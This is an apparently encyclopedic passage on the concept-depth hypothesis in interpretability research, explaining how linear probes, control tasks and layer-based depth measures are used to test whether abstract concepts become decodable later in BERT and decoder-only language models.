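# Concept depth: whether harder or more abstract concepts become linearly decodable at later layers of language models

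## How a linear probe gives a concept a depth

A language model passes a text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer reworks the output of the one before it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, can take the numbers the network holds at any layer and test whether a simple classifier can tell from them, for example, whether a film review is positive or whether a statement about a city is true. The depth of a concept is roughly the first layer at which this test succeeds.

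According to the concept-depth hypothesis, simple concepts become linearly decodable in early layers, and harder or more abstract concepts only in later ones. *Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed the name and tested the idea on nine datasets with nine open models. The underlying observation is older. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, cites earlier findings that lower layers of language models deal with local features of a sentence and higher layers with global ones. The intuition is that a layer can only build on what the layers below it have produced, so concepts that require more processing should become decodable later. This seems plausible, but the claim needs a scale for depth and another for difficulty, and researchers have defined both in ways that can conflict.

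### Hidden states

Most of the models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called the embedding, which counts as layer 0. Each later layer is one transformer block. In each block, an attention step brings information from other tokens into each token's vector, a feed-forward network processes each vector separately, and the block adds the results to the incoming vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. It is also called the residual stream, because the blocks add to it instead of replacing it. In a model with seven billion parameters, this vector typically has 4,096 entries.

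Models differ in their number of layers, so comparisons between them normally use relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Of the models that Jin and colleagues used, Gemma-2B has 18 layers and LLaMA-2 7B has 32, so layer 9 of the Gemma model and layer 16 of the LLaMA model both have a relative depth of 0.5.

A review of thirty tokens has thirty hidden states at each layer, but the classifier needs one vector per review. Some researchers use the last token's vector. In GPT-style models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text. Others average over all tokens, as *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) does for pairs of words in short sentences. The choice matters less in BERT, where attention runs in both directions.

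In a GPT-style model, the choice between probing the last token and probing the average over tokens can by itself change a concept's measured depth. The film-review prompts of Jin and colleagues end with a fixed instruction to judge whether the review is positive or negative, so the last token has the same embedding in every prompt. A classifier that sees only this token has almost no information about the review at layer 0, whereas the average already includes the embedding of a word like "worst". A concept with a strong lexical cue (a word whose presence alone predicts the label) may therefore be readable at layer 0 from the average but only some layers later from the last token, even with the same model and reviews.

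### The probe and its scores

The classifier is a linear probe, in most cases a logistic regression. The language model itself stays frozen. For text $i$ with hidden state $h_i$ and label $y_i$ (0 or 1), the probe computes a probability

$$p_i = \sigma(\theta^{\top} h_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $\theta$ holds one weight for each entry of the hidden state. Training looks for the weights that minimise

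$$J(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2n}\sum_{j}\theta_j^2 .$$

The bracketed part is the logistic loss, which grows when the probe assigns a low probability to the correct label. The last term is an L2 penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Jin and colleagues fit one such probe per layer on 80 per cent of the examples and score it on the remaining 20 per cent. All the depth measurements come from the curve of these scores plotted against the layers.

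The penalty and the held-out examples both matter. StrategyQA, one of the nine datasets, has 2,290 questions, about 1,830 of which are used for training. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can nearly always fit that many training labels perfectly, even random ones, so only its score on unseen examples is informative. Hidden states also differ in scale across layers, so the same penalty $\lambda$ restrains the probe more at some layers than at others. Diera and Scherp avoid this by rescaling every entry with its mean and standard deviation on the training set.

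Depth is measured with a linear probe because an unrestricted probe on all the token embeddings could in principle extract every concept at layer 0. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a representation loses no information, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Token embeddings in their original order lose no information about the text. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of a layer's activations, so it identifies the layer by which the model has computed enough for such a sum to recover the concept.

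Probes are usually scored by accuracy, the share of correct answers, which is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. CommonClaim, a set of everyday statements in the study by Jin and colleagues, is an example. On LLaMA-2 7B, the probe's accuracy is 0.740 at the first layer and 0.753 halfway up the network. Accuracy barely rises over these fifteen layers, and Jin and colleagues count CommonClaim among the tasks that models understand in shallow layers. But the F1 score rises from 0.031 to 0.477 over the same layers.

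F1 looks at how well the probe finds one particular class, usually the rarer one:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

with $TP$ the members it finds, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the members it misses. Take 1,000 invented statements, 260 of them in the rarer class, and a probe that picks out eight and is right about four. It gets 740 of the 1,000 right, and its F1 is 8/268, or 0.03. Those are almost exactly the first-layer figures for CommonClaim, and they describe a probe that has learned little more than to give the common answer. Always giving the common answer would also score 0.740 here, which is why the majority-class baseline belongs next to any accuracy.

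AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen member of the class a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. It does not depend on the threshold that separates yes from no, or on how common the class is, and 0.5 means no information. For CommonClaim, AUC is 0.617 at the first layer and 0.699 a quarter of the way through the layers. The first layer therefore has a weak signal, too weak to change the probe's yes-or-no answers, and the signal gets stronger in layers where accuracy stays flat.

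### From a curve to a single depth

Write $a_l$ for the accuracy at layer $l$, $L$ for the number of layers and $c$ for the accuracy expected by chance.

The onset layer is the first $l$ at which $a_l$ reaches a fixed threshold. Jin and colleagues, for example, treat 0.7 as the mark of effective comprehension. The onset layer is the most literal reading of "becomes decodable", but it mixes up where $a_l$ rises with how high it ends. A concept that ends at 0.98 will tend to cross 0.7 sooner than one that ends at 0.75, even if both curves rise over the same layers. A concept that never reaches 0.7 has no depth by this measure.

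Dividing by the peak removes that problem. The depth is then the first layer at which

$$\frac{a_l - c}{a_{\max} - c} \geq q,$$

with $q$ set to 0.9, say. The price is that a concept whose probe never does better than 0.55 on a balanced task also gets a depth, and in that case the ratio is mostly noise.

The peak layer is the layer with the highest accuracy. It is hard to identify when accuracy plateaus. On 200 test examples, an accuracy of 0.8 has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, and the middle layers of a network often differ by less than that, so which of them scores highest may be due to luck. Another option is the layer with the steepest rise, meaning the largest gain $a_l - a_{l-1}$. This works well for curves that jump but picks a more or less arbitrary layer on curves that climb gradually. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling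 Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the checkpoints of a model in training instead of its layers.

Finally there is the accuracy-weighted mean layer, which Diera and Scherp call the centre of mass:

$$\text{mean layer} = \frac{\sum_l l\,a_l}{\sum_l a_l}.$$

The accuracy-weighted mean layer uses the whole curve, which makes it stable, but it is also stable partly because it hardly responds to changes in the curve. Layers where the probe performs at chance still contribute their chance accuracy, which pulls the mean towards the middle of the network. Suppose a model has ten layers, and accuracy on a balanced task is 0.5 until some layer and 0.9 from there on. Jumps at layers 2, 6 and 10 give means of 5.7, 6.2 and 5.8. Subtracting chance from each accuracy before weighting fixes this, and the means become 6, 8 and 10. Diera and Scherp use raw accuracies and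 find mean layers near a relative depth of 0.5 for every word relation in every model they tried, while the peak layers vary without a consistent order. Since raw accuracies pull the mean towards the middle, a mean near 0.5 is weak evidence that the relations are really in the middle layers.

Some studies define their own measures of depth, such as the expected layer in work on BERT, Jin and colleagues' jumping and converging points, and the belief point.

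This numerical example uses two invented concepts in a ten-layer model to show how much the choice matters. Both have balanced labels, so chance is 0.5.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Concept B | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

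| Measure | A | B | Shallower concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset layer, threshold 0.70 | 2 | 5 | A |
| Onset layer, threshold 0.85 | 9 | 5 | B |
| 90% of peak, corrected for chance | 9 | 5 | B |
| Peak layer | 10 | 6 | B |
| Steepest rise | 2 | 5 | A |
| Accuracy-weighted mean layer | 5.8 | 6.0 | A |

Concept A comes three layers before concept B when measured by onset at 0.70, but four layers after it when measured by peak layer. Raising the onset threshold to 0.85 also reverses the order. All of these measures are valid. A's curve is what one might expect if a few helpful words in the text let the probe partly succeed in early layers, with slow improvement after that. B looks more like a concept that the model computes within one or two layers and that then becomes less decodable. If A were the supposedly easy concept, a study that reported onsets at 0.70 would confirm the hypothesis and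 a study that reported peaks would refute it, using the same twenty probes.

### Random labels and untrained networks

This reading of the accuracy curve assumes that a probe's accuracy reflects what the model represents at each layer. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who helped introduce linear probes in 2016, compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Hewitt and Liang compare them instead to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on the material. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which can do well by learning that the word "walk" goes with the label "verb". Such a probe needs only to recognise the word, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the model represents the word's role in the sentence.

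The control task of Hewitt and Liang measures how far this kind of memorising can go. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of the same 45 that the real task uses, and every occurrence of the word keeps that tag whatever its context. A new probe of the same kind then learns the random tags from the same hidden states. The only way to succeed is to identify the word and remember its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

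$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The test case was ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers that predates the wide use of transformers. On the first layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2 per cent of words correctly and got 71.2 per cent on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added a tenth of a point on the real task but made the probe far better at memorising, which is a good practical reason for keeping probes linear.

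The comparison between ELMo's layers is more troubling for concept depth. The first layer represents parts of speech slightly better than the second by accuracy (97.2 against 96.6), but the second is well ahead by selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover closer to the input, so probes on the first layer rely on it more. If that holds generally, raw accuracy will make any concept with strong lexical cues look shallower than it is. The reversal is less clear for their other task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, where their linear-type probe has nearly equal selectivity on the first layer (6.7) and the second (6.2).

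Hewitt and Liang also ran the probes on an untrained network, with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors. These probes reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on parts of speech, only 0.3 points below those on ELMo's second layer. This small gap understates what that layer learned about parts of speech in training, because the untrained network's selectivity was only 20.6, which means its probes relied much more on recognising words than the second layer's did. Belinkov reviews several other studies in which probes recovered a good deal from random networks. A depth study would naturally use this baseline by computing the whole curve for a randomly initialised copy of the model and attributing only the gap between the two curves to training.

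Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to control tasks because giving each word a fixed random tag removes the ambiguity that makes real tagging interesting, so the best possible model for the control task simply memorises the tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the control score reflects the probe alone, because accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the same probes ran on a random model. In the ELMo experiments, that accuracy rose instead, perhaps because the untrained network still received trained word vectors. In both cases, the score depends on the representation as well as the probe. Low selectivity also doesn't show whether the probe relied on spurious features or relevant ones, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

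A bigger difficulty for this subject is that most of the concepts in the depth literature belong to whole sentences, such as whether a review is positive or a claim is false. Belinkov remarks that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to sentence-level properties. A probe can learn random tags for words because the same words recur in the test set, but sentences rarely recur, so a probe trained on random sentence labels will score at chance on new ones. Selectivity then reduces to accuracy minus chance, which can be calculated without a control task. Wang and colleagues extend the idea partway by assigning random labels to pairs and triples of neighbouring words in tasks about word sequences. For sentiment or truth, comparing with an untrained network and carefully removing lexical cues are more usable checks.

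### Three meanings of "harder"

In the literature, "harder" can mean that models answer less accurately when asked directly. Jin and colleagues put every item of their datasets as a yes-or-no question to three chat models (LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2-7B-Instruct) and averaged the scores. The IMDb film reviews were easiest, at 0.938. Coinflip was hardest, at 0.592. In that dataset, several people in turn flip or do not flip a coin, and the model has to say whether it still shows heads. This measure has the advantage of being numerical and independent of the probes, but sloppy labels or an awkward prompt, which have nothing to do with complexity, will also make a dataset "hard".

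"Harder" can also mean more abstract, according to a chosen ranking. The abstract of *Exploring Concept Depth* ranks its tasks as factual, emotional and inferential, in order of increasing complexity. Linguists also rank phenomena from grammar through meaning to common sense. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, found some support for this ranking without training a classifier on labels. Li fitted a Gaussian distribution to the hidden states of ordinary sentences at each layer and measured how improbable a deviant sentence was under it. In RoBERTa, sentences with grammatical errors generally stood out at earlier layers than those with errors of meaning. Violations of common sense did not stand out at any layer, which fits the ranking only if one assumes that they would have stood out in a deeper network.

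Another kind of difficulty is the number of steps an answer takes. It relates most directly to layers, because each layer can do only a limited amount of computation, so a chain of dependent steps has to span several layers. It is also the easiest to vary on its own. For example, one can add a fifth person to a coin-flip question without changing the vocabulary or topic.

The three meanings rank the same datasets differently. Nothing in Coinflip is abstract, yet chat models do worst on it. CommonClaim is the second hardest of the nine datasets by prompted accuracy (0.649), harder than StrategyQA (0.697), but Jin and colleagues call CommonClaim easy and StrategyQA complex because of the shape of the probe curves. In describing their set-up, they classify as easy any dataset on which probes do well in the initial or middle layers. Under that rule, "easy concepts are shallow" is true by definition,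 so the hypothesis cannot fail. They also report a significant correlation between prompted accuracy and the probe results, and only that correlation can count as evidence.

### Decodable is not the same as used

Even a well-controlled depth only describes what a probe can extract. Researchers train the probe after the model is finished, and the procedure doesn't check whether the model's later layers use the same information. Belinkov considers this a main limitation of the method and reports mixed results from attempts to test it. One group shifted hidden states in the direction found by a probe for singular and plural, and the model's grammatical agreement improved, so the model apparently used that information. Another group removed information about parts of speech and syntactic relations from the hidden states and found that high probe accuracy did not reliably predict how much the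 model's performance would drop.

A model can give the wrong answer even when a linear probe can recover the right one from its activations. Karim and colleagues report such a case in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026). They assign a value to one name, add filler, assign a value to a second name, and then ask the model about the first. On the trials where Qwen2.5-3B named the wrong value after 256 tokens of filler, a linear probe on its last layer recovered the right one 74 per cent of the time, against about 2 per cent by chance.

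Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small, two-layer transformers to close nested brackets. A probe could decode the number of open brackets from the hidden states (on the harder variants, its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true count), yet deleting the directions that carried the count did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, and further interventions suggest that the count helps to steer that attention. Larger models may behave differently. In work on larger models, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed a probe for true and false statements and found that the features best aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

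The layer where a concept is easiest to decode can differ from the layer where the model uses it most, which matters for any measure of concept depth based on probes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes read the count easily from the image patches that contain the objects, but replacing those patches' hidden states with others no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers the replacement did change the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, probes were informative from layer 0 to layer 15, while intervention had its largest effect at layer 5. The onset in that model would be layer 0, five layers before the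 largest effect.

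## Linguistic tasks in BERT, from parts of speech to coreference

The idea that a model's layers follow a hierarchy of tasks became popular through work on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT learned to fill in masked words from the words on both sides of them. Its base version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and its large version has 24 layers and 340 million. Both are tiny by the standards of 2026, so the experiments on them are now mainly of historical interest, but later work on concept depth adopted the idea of a hierarchy across layers.

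Before neural networks became standard, natural language processing (NLP) systems usually worked as a pipeline. One program labelled each word's part of speech, and the next used those labels to parse the sentence. Later programs found names, identified who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally linked expressions that refer to the same thing (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order, although nobody had designed them to. They found that, on average, the layers do, with parts of speech first, followed by parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. "Harder" here means later in this order, which comes from linguistics and engineering practice and may not match how hard the tasks are for a model.

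### Edge probing

Edge probing puts very different linguistic tasks into one format. Each example marks one or two spans of words in a sentence, and a classifier labels the span or the relation between the two. One of Tenney and colleagues' example sentences begins "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board". The tasks would apply to it roughly as follows.

| Task | What the classifier labels | Example |
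|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | One word | "join" is a verb |
| Constituents | One span | "the board" is a noun phrase |
| Dependencies | Two words | "Vinken" is the subject of "join" |
| Named entities | One span | "Pierre Vinken" is a person |
| Semantic roles | A verb and a span | "the board" is what someone joins |
| Semantic proto-roles | A verb and a span | Vinken joins deliberately |
| Relation classification | Two spans | Vinken is a member, the board is the group |
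| Coreference | Two spans | a later "he" refers to Vinken |

BERT stays frozen and the classifier has the same design for every task, so differences between tasks can't come from differences in probe design. The classifier is given the spans and only has to label them. However, it is a small neural network, which is more flexible than a linear probe, so the BERT results are about how easily a probe can extract information and only loosely about linear decodability.

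### Mixing weights and the expected layer

Tenney and colleagues measured depth in two ways. In the first, the classifier receives a weighted average of all the layers, a technique that comes from ELMo. For token $i$ and task $\tau$, with $L$ layers,

$$\bar{h}_i = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_\tau = \mathrm{softmax}(a_\tau).$$

The softmax ensures that the weights are positive and sum to one. Training sets $a_\tau$ together with the rest of the classifier, so layers that help with the task should get larger weights. The summary statistic is the centre of gravity of these weights, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\tau^{(\ell)}$.

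If training leaves the weights nearly equal, the centre of gravity falls in the middle of the network whatever the task, so Tenney and colleagues also report how far the weights are from uniform. But even very uneven weights only show which layers the classifier relies on when it has access to all of them. A layer can get a large weight even if a lower layer already holds the same information.

Their second method, cumulative scoring, deals with this. It trains a series of classifiers, where $P_\tau^{(\ell)}$ receives only layers 0 to $\ell$. The gain from adding layer $\ell$ is

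$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)}),$$

where the score is F1. The expected layer weights each layer by its gain:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}.$$

Here are invented scores for two tasks in a four-layer model.

| Highest layer included | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Expected layer |
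|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| Task B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 2.9 |

Task A gains 0.10 from layer 1, 0.04 from layer 2, 0.01 from layer 3 and nothing from layer 4. Its expected layer is (1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.01) / 0.15 = 1.4. Most of task B's gain comes from layers 3 and 4.

The expected layer is a better average than the accuracy-weighted mean layer, because a layer that adds nothing has no weight and can't pull the result towards the middle. It also differs from an onset layer because it uses the score at layer 0 only as a baseline for the gains. If a classifier scores 0.95 on the embeddings alone and gains its last few points at layer 10, the onset layer at a threshold of 0.70 is 0, while the expected layer is 10. The expected layer shows where BERT adds information that the lower layers lacked, but it doesn't measure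 how much of the task was already solvable from the words themselves.

Cumulative scoring also can't detect when later layers lose information. If some information is easy to extract at layer 5 but gone by layer 9, the classifier for layer 9 can still get it from layer 5.

### Sentences that depart from the order

The order is an average over a dataset. Tenney and colleagues also tracked the cumulative classifiers' predictions layer by layer for single sentences, and *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* reports that the order in these cases often differs from the average.

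One sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". The classifiers first labelled "toronto" as a place, then switched to an organisation (the team) between layers 3 and 7. They had already identified its semantic role, as the one being smoked, by layer 2 or 3. This reverses the average order, in which the entity type comes before the role. The reversal makes sense, because knowing that someone smoked Toronto in the playoffs gives a reader good reason to think of a team.

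In another sentence, "china today" blacks out a CNN interview, and "today" looks like an ordinary word for a date. The part-of-speech label changed from common noun to proper noun between layers 3 and 5, and the entity label changed from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5. The role of agent (the one doing the blacking out) came into consideration from layers 6 to 9. This order does follow the classical pipeline, but a classical pipeline would have passed on its first wrong label without revising it.

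Two sentences can't show how common such departures are, but they suggest that a task's expected layer depends on which examples are in the dataset. This idea became the basis of the main challenge to the 2019 result.

### Longer spans have later expected layers

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, confirmed the measurements of Tenney and colleagues but disputed what they mean. The tasks differ in how much text they involve. A part-of-speech label concerns one word, while a pronoun may refer to a name many words earlier. If BERT combines distant words in later layers than it does neighbouring ones, coreference will get a high expected layer simply because its spans are far apart.

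They defined the context length of an example as the distance from the start of the first labelled span to the end of the last one. For a named entity, this is the length of the name. They probed BERT-base on seven of the tasks, leaving out parts of speech. In the first experiment, they calculated each task's expected layer using only examples below a maximum context length, and gradually raised the maximum. The expected layers of coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relation classification rose.

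In the next experiment, Slobodkin and colleagues grouped the examples by length (0–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9 or more) and calculated an expected layer for each group. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every group, but the order reversed when dependencies of length 9 or more were compared with entities of length 3–5. Similarly, semantic roles had a higher expected layer than constituents in every group, but semantic roles of length 0–2 had a lower expected layer than constituents of length 9 or more.

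This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. Invented values for the expected layer can illustrate this, assuming that short and long examples gain equally from the layers.

| | Short examples | Long examples | Share that is long | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 4.0 | 6.0 | 80% | 5.6 |
| Named entities | 4.5 | 6.5 | 10% | 4.7 |

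Dependencies are half a layer lower than names among both short and long examples. In the whole dataset they are 0.9 layers higher, because most dependency examples are long and most name examples are short. A study that reported only the overall figure would conclude that BERT recognises names before it parses.

To compare tasks fairly, Slobodkin and colleagues impose one task's distribution of lengths on both. The result is called the natural direct effect:

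$$\mathrm{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_{c} \big(\mathbb{E}_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_2] - \mathbb{E}_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_1]\big)\, P(c \mid t_1),$$

where $c$ runs over the length ranges. In the invented example, this gives the correct half-layer difference whichever task supplies the lengths. With the real data, imposing equal lengths changed some gaps considerably. One gap shrank by 86 per cent, a drop of 0.73 layers, so about 0.85 layers became 0.12. Another became more than 50 times larger. That sounds dramatic, but the change was 1.24 layers, so the original gap was at most about 0.025 layers and there was hardly any order to begin with. Some pairs of tasks changed places.

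If every task can have any distribution of context lengths, the seven tasks can appear in 196 different orders. One of these is constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, relation classification, named entities, coreference and proto-roles, which contradicts the pipeline by putting named entities after semantic roles. This is a serious problem for inferring a sequence of processing steps from a single dataset. But seven tasks have 5,040 conceivable orders, so about 96 per cent of them remain impossible whichever examples are chosen. The gap in expected layer between semantic roles and coreference varies from notable to negligible, while proto-roles and relation classification can swap places. The 196 orders also include extreme cases in which one task has only short examples and another only long ones.

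The length-controlled figures have another limitation. To save computation, Slobodkin and colleagues trained each classifier on the whole dataset and sorted only the test examples by length. A classifier trained mostly on two-word names may do badly on nine-word names for reasons that have little to do with BERT's layers. Training a separate classifier for each length range would avoid this problem, but the training sets would be much smaller.

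Slobodkin and colleagues call context length a mediator, meaning a variable through which the task affects the layer. Coreference in ordinary text involves distant words, so BERT does typically need later layers for it than for parts of speech. But it doesn't follow that BERT needs them because coreference is more abstract. Studies of concept depth therefore have to hold context length fixed before attributing a difference in layers to abstraction.

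Li's work on deviant sentences, in which grammatical errors stood out at earlier layers than errors of meaning, partly answers this objection. Li used twelve sets of sentence pairs, most of them from psychological experiments on human readers. In nearly all of the sets, the normal and deviant sentences differ by a single token, so they are very similar in length and vocabulary. This doesn't fully equalise context length between grammar and meaning, since the word that makes a sentence odd may be near or far from the word that reveals it. Li also found that the lowest layers respond strongly to how rare a word is and that this effect weakens at higher layers, so a depth study should also hold word frequency fixed.

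### Whether layers are the right unit

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined two 2019 studies, one by Tenney and colleagues and one by Jawahar and colleagues. The latter had placed surface features in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Niu, Lu and Penn concluded that this separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". Their own probe, GridLoc, accounts for a token's position in the sentence, the round of training and the random seed as well as the layer. With it, they found stronger regularities than those across layers.

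Niu and colleagues raise a broader objection than the one about context length. Slobodkin and colleagues still compare tasks by layer and explain how to do it properly. Niu and colleagues accept that BERT's structure reflects linguistic categories, but they doubt that depth is the best way to describe it. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) summarises their finding as a warning that earlier layer effects may be artefacts of position and training dynamics. If changing a probe's random seed can shift a task's layer by as much as the gap between two tasks, the order found in a single run means little, and repeating the run with several seeds is an easy precaution.

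### Repetitions on newer models

Most current language models are decoder-only, or GPT-style. Their tokens can't attend to later tokens, while BERT's can, so the BERT results may not carry over. Early evidence from GPT-2, released in 2019, was mixed. *When Models Know More Than They Say* cites a 2024 study by He and colleagues, which found that grammatical features were spread across all of GPT-2's layers and varied with sentence complexity.

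The widest survey of newer models, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), covers 25 models with up to eight billion parameters, including BERT, GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. For each layer, Li and Subramani train linear and non-linear classifiers to predict a word's lemma (its dictionary form, "walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as tense or number. With a linear classifier, accuracy on lemmas is between 0.8 and 1.0 in the first layers and declines towards the last. The decline is steep in some models (from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-Large, a relative of BERT) and slight in Pythia-6.9B. Accuracy on inflection is between 0.9 and 1.0 at all layers.

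Inflection is decodable from the start, probably in part because endings like "-ed" already reveal it, and it stays decodable. Word identity becomes harder to decode in later layers. A two-layer neural network recovers more of it from those layers than a linear classifier does, so at least some of the information is still there in a form the linear classifier can't extract. This pattern fits the first step of the older ordering, in which simple properties of words are available early, but it also shows that a later layer doesn't simply add new concepts to those of the layer below.

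Li and Subramani found the same contrast in six languages, including Turkish, where linear accuracy on lemmas fell from 0.95 to 0.25. But lemmas and inflection are both properties of single words, so the study doesn't test whether syntax comes before semantics or coreference in decoder-only models. Any such test would have to address Slobodkin and colleagues' objection that context length alone could put coreference last, since coreference usually connects more distant words than grammar does.

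*Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to locate exact boundaries between stages of processing, with little success. It uses small neural networks to probe for parts of speech, dependencies, named entities and semantic roles, among other properties, and estimates the layers at which one stage ends and the next begins. Resampling the data 1,000 times gave a range of plausible positions for each boundary. These ranges were 59 to 60 layers wide in Llama-3-70B, about three quarters of the network, and close to zero in Qwen1.5-14B. The paper attributes the wide ranges to a very gradual transition in the Llama model. That may be right, but resampling can move a boundary across most of that network, so the data don't show where the boundary is, or whether there is one.

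Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, avoid trained classifiers in response to the complaint that a probe may learn a property by itself. Penn also co-wrote the 2022 critique. The method compares each token's hidden state with those of the other tokens in the same text and tests whether the angle between the two vectors predicts the length of the other token's vector. A token is called a repelling magnet if vectors that point in a similar direction to its own tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long. The strength is the $R^2$ of a linear regression of length on the cosine of the angle.

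The same pattern appeared in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma3-1B and Llama3.2-3B on 100 paragraphs of about 200 words. In early layers, the repelling magnets were overwhelmingly function words such as "the" and "was". The correlation between magnet strength and whether a word is a function word or a content word reached 0.8 and then declined with depth. The decoder-only models received each text twice, and only the second copy was measured, whose tokens can attend to the whole text through the first.

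Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence, free of the weaknesses of probing, that syntax comes early and semantics late. The claim about syntax seems too strong. A short word list could mostly identify function words, so the early layers might separate them from other words without representing any sentence structure. Like Li and Subramani's result on inflection, this one shows that properties of single words are available early, but it provides little evidence about parsing, semantic roles or coreference.

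Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT for particular tasks and then replaced the strong magnets with zeros. Removing the early repelling magnets lowered part-of-speech accuracy from 91 per cent to below 10 and largely spared the semantic task, sentiment analysis. Removing the late attracting magnets had the opposite effect. Because the late deletions hurt sentiment more, they count against the explanation that deleting tokens hurts tagging more simply because tagging needs an answer for every token and sentiment only one for the whole text. Liu and colleagues ran these deletions only on BERT, so their evidence for Qwen, Gemma and Llama remains a correlation between word class and the geometry of the early layers.

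## Nine classification datasets in Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen

Jin and colleagues named the hypothesis in *Exploring Concept Depth*, which they released as a preprint in April 2024 and presented at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in January 2025. The BERT studies mostly compared labels for words and pairs of words, while this study uses decoder-only models and labels for whole texts. Jin and colleagues fitted a linear probe at each layer of nine models: Gemma 2B and 7B, LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, and five Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The LLaMA models are chat-tuned and the others are base models, so differences between families may partly reflect that tuning. All nine models date from 2023 or early 2024, and the researchers list the lack of very large models as a limitation.

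### Datasets and prompts

Each of the nine datasets asks a question with two possible answers.

| Dataset | Category | Items | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Fact | 1,496 | Is this statement about a city's location true? |
| CommonClaim | Fact | 6,000 | Is this everyday statement true? |
| Counterfact | Fact | 4,000 | Is this statement, often about something obscure, true? |
| HateEval | Emotion | 6,000 | Is this tweet hate speech? |
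| STSA | Emotion | 6,920 | Is this sentence from a film review positive? |
| IMDb | Emotion | 2,000 | Is this film review positive? |
| Sarcasm | Emotion | 6,000 | Is this headline sarcastic? |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning | 2,290 | What is the answer to this question, which needs several unstated steps? |
| Coinflip | Reasoning | 500 | Does the coin still show heads? |

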